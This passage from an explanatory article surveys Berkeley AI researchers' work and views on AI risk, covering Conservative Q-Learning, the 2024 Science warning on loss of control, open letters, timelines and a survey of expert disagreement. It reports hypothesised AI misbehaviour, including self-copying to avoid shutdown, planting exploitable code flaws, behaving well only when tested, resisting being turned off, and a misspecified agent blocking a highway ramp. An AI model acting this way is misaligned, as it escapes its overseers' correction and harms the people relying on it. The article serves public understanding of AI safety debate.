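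Steinhardt has kept his Berkeley position. His profile for SCAI, a Singapore conference on AI, lists him as an associate professor of statistics and of electrical engineering and computer sciences. In his profile for MATS, a research training program, he describes himself as an assistant professor and part of BAIR. The SCAI title is probably more recent, since assistant professors are promoted to associate professor.

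### Learning from recorded data

Levine earned his doctorate at Stanford before joining the Berkeley faculty. He also co-founded Physical Intelligence, which develops general-purpose AI models for controlling robots. Much of his research is about reinforcement learning. He developed the soft actor-critic algorithm with Abbeel and others, and Pan and colleagues used it to train their insulin agents.

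Ordinary reinforcement learning needs many trials, which can be slow, expensive or dangerous in the real world. In offline reinforcement learning, the machine learns only from a fixed set of records, such as logs of robots or people doing a task. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), on which Levine is the last author, addresses a problem that arises because the machine can't try anything out.

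Suppose a robot has to lift a pot. Gripping the handle gives a reward of 6, the rim 5, and the lid only 2, because the lid comes off. In the records of past attempts, 80% used the handle, 20% used the rim, and none used the lid. The robot learns a function $Q(s,a)$, its estimate of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The records keep this estimate accurate for the handle and the rim. For the lid, the robot can only guess from other cases, and suppose it guesses 9.

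The robot picks the action with the highest estimate, so it grips the lid. With many untried actions, some guesses will be too high and some too low, and choosing the highest tends to select the worst overestimates. The error also spreads to earlier steps, because the value of each step depends partly on the estimated value of the next. If the robot discounts the next step's value by a factor of 0.9, it values moving its arm toward the pot at 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 instead of the correct 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. A robot that could experiment would try the lid, drop the pot and correct its estimate, but an offline robot can't test its guesses this way.

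Conservative Q-Learning deliberately lowers the estimates for actions that the records don't support. One version chooses $Q$ to minimize

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big].$$

The last term is the usual one, and it pulls the estimate for each recorded action toward a target $y$, the recorded reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. The first term lowers the estimates, especially the highest ones. The second raises the estimate for each action in proportion to how often it appears in the records, a distribution written $\hat\pi_\beta$. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the first two terms.

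In the pot example, suppose $\alpha$ is 1, the task ends after one grip, and each update moves the estimates by the full slope of the formula.

| | Handle | Rim | Lid |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Share of records | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| First estimate | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| After one update | 6.75 | 5.18 | 8.06 |
| After four updates | 6.51 | 5.37 | 6.26 |

After four updates, the robot's estimate is highest for the handle. The records keep the first two estimates close to the truth, but no record corrects the estimate for the lid, which would keep falling even if the lid were the best grip.

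Kumar and colleagues proved that if $\alpha$ is large enough, then with high probability the robot will not overestimate the value of its overall way of acting. Single estimates can still be too high, as the handle's is here. The proof also assumes that every action appears at least occasionally in each recorded situation, so it doesn't cover missing actions. In experiments, the method often earned two to five times as much reward as earlier offline methods. On several sets of records from people, it was the only one that beat plain imitation.

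The drawback is excessive caution, which later researchers have tried to reduce. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) estimate values from longer stretches of recorded sequences instead of single steps. This keeps the estimates closer to the real value of the recorded behavior. Their method did better than single-step methods on a standard set of tasks.

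The main safety benefit is that a machine can learn without trying dangerous things and without being overconfident about actions it has never seen. The robot in an assistance game has a reason to consult a person when it is unsure, whereas a robot trained this way keeps to what its records support. Relying on records helps less in situations they don't cover at all, which Kumar and colleagues acknowledged can arise once the robot is in use.

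### How far the two problems are alike

The robot that grips the lid and the agent that blocks the ramp both try to maximize a score that is too high in some cases, which leads them to those cases. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the same effect in language models trained on human ratings. It treats the learned reward as a mixture of what people would really accept and some irrelevant feature that the ratings happened to favor. Training then pushes the model toward answers with a high reward, whether the reward reflects what people would accept or the irrelevant feature.

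But the errors have different causes. The robot misjudges the reward it would get from its action on the lid, and a single attempt would correct the mistake. The highway agent may correctly predict that blocking the ramp raises average speed, and more driving would only confirm this. More experience and better estimates therefore tend to fix the robot's error but can make the highway agent's worse.

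Conservative Q-Learning could still help with a wrong reward if the recorded behavior was good. If every recorded driver had merged, the method would lower its value estimate for stopping on the ramp, because the data had no examples of it. But if enough drivers had stopped and average speeds had risen, it would learn to stop too.

Training on human ratings can involve both problems. A reward learned from a limited number of ratings will be wrong about unfamiliar answers, which more ratings could fix. It will also be wrong wherever an answer has misled the raters, as in the Dragan group's experiments with simulated users, and more ratings from the same people would reinforce the mistake.

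## Where the faculty agree and disagree about AI risk

The strongest evidence of agreement among BAIR's faculty is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a short article published in *Science* in May 2024. In it, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues warned that people could irreversibly lose control of advanced AI. Five of the 25 authors, including both of BAIR's leaders, are Berkeley professors: Abbeel, Darrell, Dragan, Russell and Dawn Song.

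Song works on computer security. In 2018, she and her colleagues used a few stickers to make an image classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. She also studies how models leak private data they were trained on and how well AI agents can find and exploit software flaws.

### What the five professors signed

According to the article, an AI system could end up pursuing a goal that nobody intended, either because its rewards are flawed or because its training data never covers every situation. If the system is also good at hacking, persuasion and planning, it could win people's trust, acquire money and copy itself to other servers so that no one can easily stop it. It could also plant security flaws in the code it writes and exploit them later.

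Bengio and colleagues describe a second way people could lose control, which doesn't require AI systems to scheme. If AI systems become faster and cheaper than human workers, a company or an army that pays people to check every decision would fall behind one that doesn't. People would hand over control gradually, with a sensible reason for each step.

The paper says that AI that outperforms people in many critical areas might arrive in this decade or the next. It gives no probability of losing control of AI, and it acknowledges that researchers disagree about how extreme risks arise. The five professors therefore agreed that the danger is serious enough to prepare for now, but they may have quite different guesses about how likely it is.

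They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety, and asked big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They wanted governments to protect whistleblowers and to require companies to report incidents and give outside auditors full access to the most powerful models from the start of development. Developers would have to make a "safety case", a structured argument that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, and would be legally liable for harm they could have foreseen and prevented. They also wanted governments to be ready to license the most capable systems, or to halt their development if their abilities became worrying enough.

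Abbeel, Darrell and Song all disclosed roles in start-ups. But the paper proposed the strictest rules only for the few most powerful systems and aimed to spare low-risk academic research, so the rules would probably have had little effect on these start-ups and most Berkeley labs. They would matter much more at Amazon, where Abbeel now runs the work on large language models. We can't tell from his 2024 signature how he views the rules in that job.

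### The open letters

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) lists Russell among the early signatories.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Russell, Dragan, Song and Steinhardt signed it, as did Mark Nitzberg, BAIR's head of strategic outreach.

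In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a third statement, which Russell also signed. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it.

Other BAIR professors may have signed the first and third letters, which have tens of thousands of signatures or more. A missing name would prove little, because people who share the concern may dislike the wording, distrust the organizers or never sign letters. The signatures do show that some of Russell's colleagues also support treating extinction as a serious risk and preparing strict measures in advance. They are much weaker evidence that his colleagues wanted to stop training in 2023.

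### Could people lose control?

Sergey Levine has accepted for years that AI could threaten humanity's existence. In 2020 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that such threats could come from malicious people, from systems with fatal flaws, or from systems that are too capable. He was much more concerned about the first two, and most of all about malicious people, because they have been the ones to cause trouble throughout history.

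When asked about Russell's work, Levine said the alignment problem was important but that he was more worried about objectives "not optimized well enough". A self-driving car that fails to brake for a pedestrian may have a good objective but be bad at achieving it. Levine expected that systems would at some point optimize their objectives too well, so in 2020 his disagreement with Russell was largely about which problem would come first. He discussed the danger of insufficiently intelligent machines again on Abbeel's podcast, The Robot Brains Podcast, in the episode *Sergey Levine explains the challenges of real world robotics*.

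The best reply is that history contains no machines more capable than people, so it provides little evidence about them. The remedies can also conflict, since better optimization led to a worse result in the case of the cars that learned to block the highway ramp.

Alison Gopnik, a BAIR member and psychologist who studies how children learn, objects to thinking of large models mainly as intelligent agents. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, a 2025 article in *Science*, she and Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans instead compared the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use what other people know. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether a language model will want to take over.

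Gopnik's experiments are consistent with this view. In a 2023 paper, she, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy asked children, adults and language models how to draw a circle without a compass. The choices included a ruler, which people associate with drawing but which doesn't help, and a teapot, which has a round base to trace. The models were worse than the people at finding the unusual but useful object. Those models are now old, however, so the result is poor evidence of a permanent limit.

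A stronger reply is that developers can turn a model into an agent. Bengio and colleagues pointed out that others had quickly adapted GPT-4 to browse the web, design and carry out chemistry experiments, and use other software. Gopnik's comparison is also less reassuring than it seems, because people often struggle to control markets and bureaucracies even though these have no minds of their own. The gradual handover that Bengio and colleagues describe could happen even if she is right about what the models are.

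Michael Jordan, a Berkeley statistician and computer scientist, thinks the field has the wrong goal. In his 2018 essay *Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, he argued that the focus on imitating human intelligence distracted from the need for a new branch of engineering to make systems of data, machines and people reliable. His example was an ultrasound scan of his unborn child. A doctor found white spots on the scan and warned of a higher risk of Down syndrome, but Jordan discovered that the study behind the warning had used a lower-resolution machine. He concluded that the newer machine was probably picking up noise, and that other parents were getting the same false alarm.

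Bengio and colleagues would call this a false choice, since they wanted action on both present and future harms. The ultrasound error also resembles a technical problem they listed, that systems can fail in conditions their data didn't cover. But Jordan's example didn't involve powerful AI, so rules for only the most powerful models would not have prevented it. His point about priorities therefore still holds, though it is no reason to think that more capable systems will stay under control.

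### How soon?

In 2021, Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict AI progress on several tests. They expected the best system to solve 12.7% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics questions, by mid-2022. It solved 50.3%. In *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, a 2023 post, he predicted that language models in 2030 would probably be better than people at coding, hacking and mathematics.

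In a 2025 interview with Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Levine said that robots able to run a household would probably take less than ten years. When pressed for a number, he accepted five years as his median, or around 2030. This estimate depended on solving some open research questions and on a bit of luck. He expects the robots to start with narrow jobs under human supervision and to learn from their mistakes, which are usually less serious in a kitchen than on a road.

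Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist, is much less optimistic. In *Science Robotics* in August 2025, he argued that robots face a "100,000-year data gap". That is roughly how long a person would need to read the text used to train a large language model, and no comparable record of robot movements exists. Goldberg wants to use conventional engineering to build robots useful enough to sell, then collect data from them as they work. Levine also wants robots in use early so that they can gather experience. The two differ more on timelines than on plans, and they mainly disagree about how much data a robot needs if it can use knowledge from language models.

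Malik doubted that language models had much knowledge robots could use. At a Stanford workshop in 2021, he called them "castles in the air" because their language had no basis in seeing, moving and touching. He thinks AI should develop more as animals did, with perception and movement before language. The best reply is probably Levine's. He told Patel that a robot can now query a language model about what will happen if it walks past a sign warning of a slippery floor, and get a sensible answer. Five years earlier, he said, roboticists had basically no idea how to give a machine that kind of common sense.

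These arguments about robots have only limited relevance to loss of control, because most of the routes that worried Bengio and colleagues involve software, money and human cooperation, which don't require robots. But robots could speed up AI by helping to build data centers, and Levine thinks they could help "in principle, quite a lot". The household robot he described would also work for six months or a year on a single set of instructions, checking in with its owner on Mondays, so it could pursue a slightly wrong goal for a long time.

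### What counts as evidence?

Nobody can run an experiment on losing control of a system that doesn't exist yet, so Steinhardt gives some weight to thought experiments about very capable systems as well as to measured trends. Others at Berkeley are wary of drawing conclusions far beyond the measurements, which can themselves be misleading.

In 2019, Berkeley computer scientist Ben Recht and three colleagues rebuilt the test set for ImageNet, a standard image recognition benchmark, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The accuracy of existing models fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The models that had done best on the old test still tended to do best on the new one, so the progress was real even though the original scores overstated the models' accuracy. The result isn't evidence of Recht's views on extreme risk, but it is a good reason to distrust any forecast based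 on a single benchmark.

Unreliable tests can also support the case for caution. Bengio and colleagues noted that a test can reveal a dangerous ability but can't rule one out, since the model may do better in a slightly different setting or after further training. They also warned that an advanced system might behave well only because it was being tested. They concluded that developers should have to show that their systems are safe. Someone who thinks the danger is speculative would instead want critics to show harm first.

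Song has also supported a middle course. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, a 2025 article in *Science* that she wrote with Emma Pierson and others, argues that policy should rest on evidence and help produce it, for example by requiring companies to be more open and protecting outside researchers who test their models. This approach is useful whichever side is right, but it doesn't settle what to do if a dangerous system arrives before the evidence does.

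### What should governments do?

Russell wants developers to prove safety first. In July 2023 he told a US Senate hearing that regulators should take systems that break certain rules off the market, and that a system should be shut down if it copies itself or breaks into other computers. Of the 2025 superintelligence statement he wrote, according to The Daily Beast, "It's simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". That description is generous, because the statement demands a prohibition. The ban would end only if developers convinced scientists that they had made the technology safe and the public also approved, and public approval is a political condition. Russell's tone has since become harsher. In February, Bove (2026) reported his warning that big technology companies were gambling with the future of the human species.

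Dragan has backed a more conditional approach. In July 2026, as Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, she joined more than 1,200 other employees of leading AI labs in signing "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). She, Russell and the others had made a similar request in 2024, that governments be able to halt development. She and Russell differ mostly on whether the conditions for stopping have already been met.

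Not all the doubters oppose regulation. Gopnik and her co-authors pointed out that societies developed new rules and institutions to cope with earlier cultural technologies, and they expected societies to need new ones again. Levine told Patel that education is people's best protection against the harmful effects of change. That is reasonable advice about jobs, but education wouldn't help anyone correct a machine that had escaped control.

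| Professor | Main position | Latest statement used here |
|---|---|---|
| Russell | Developers must show that superintelligence is safe before building it | 2026 |
| Dragan | Extreme risk is serious; governments need tools to slow AI if necessary | 2026 |
| Song | Extreme risk is serious; policy should use evidence and help produce it | 2025 |
| Abbeel, Darrell | Co-signed the warning about loss of control and the call for strict rules | 2024 |
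| Steinhardt | Extinction risk is a priority; AI may change faster than trends suggest | 2023 |
| Levine | The threat is real, but malicious people and unreliable systems worried him more | 2020 on risk, 2025 on robots |
| Gopnik | Large models are cultural technologies, not agents | 2025 |
| Goldberg | Robots lack the data for rapid progress | 2025 |
| Malik | Language models lack a basis in perception and movement | 2021 |
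| Recht | Benchmark scores can overstate what models can do | 2019 |
| Jordan | The priority should be reliable systems of people, data and machines | 2018 |

AI has changed a great deal since the oldest of these statements, and the people who made them may have changed their minds. Independent sources don't clearly show whether Jordan, Recht and Goldberg currently belong to BAIR.

### Why experts disagree

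One popular explanation is that the doubters haven't studied the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this with a survey of AI experts. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. About two thirds were academics.

The answers formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own and that we can always turn them off. People in the other saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The first group knew less about AI safety research. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared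 with 41% of the rest.

Field suggested that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but his evidence is thin. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a machine reason to stay switched on, correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risk, and accounted for about 5% of the variation in the answers. He also recruited most of his safety researchers through a safety fellowship, which was bound to produce some people who were both well informed and worried. The group was tiny too, with average scores all consistent with just seven people.

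In a small experiment within the survey, each participant read one of four texts, including a short piece by Russell on the dangers of misaligned AI, and then answered the same questions again. Participants rated Russell's text the most convincing, but none of the texts clearly changed their opinions. This is weak evidence that ignorance is not the main cause of doubt, because each participant read only one short text.

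Unfamiliarity is an especially poor explanation for the disagreement at Berkeley. When asked directly about Russell's work, Levine ranked the dangers differently, and Gopnik draws on her own research to reject the idea of models as agents. The division between tool and agent fits Gopnik better than Levine, who builds machines that act on their own yet told Patel that a robot is more like a car or a bulldozer than a mechanical person.

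Levine's position fits another result from Field's survey better. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both statements.
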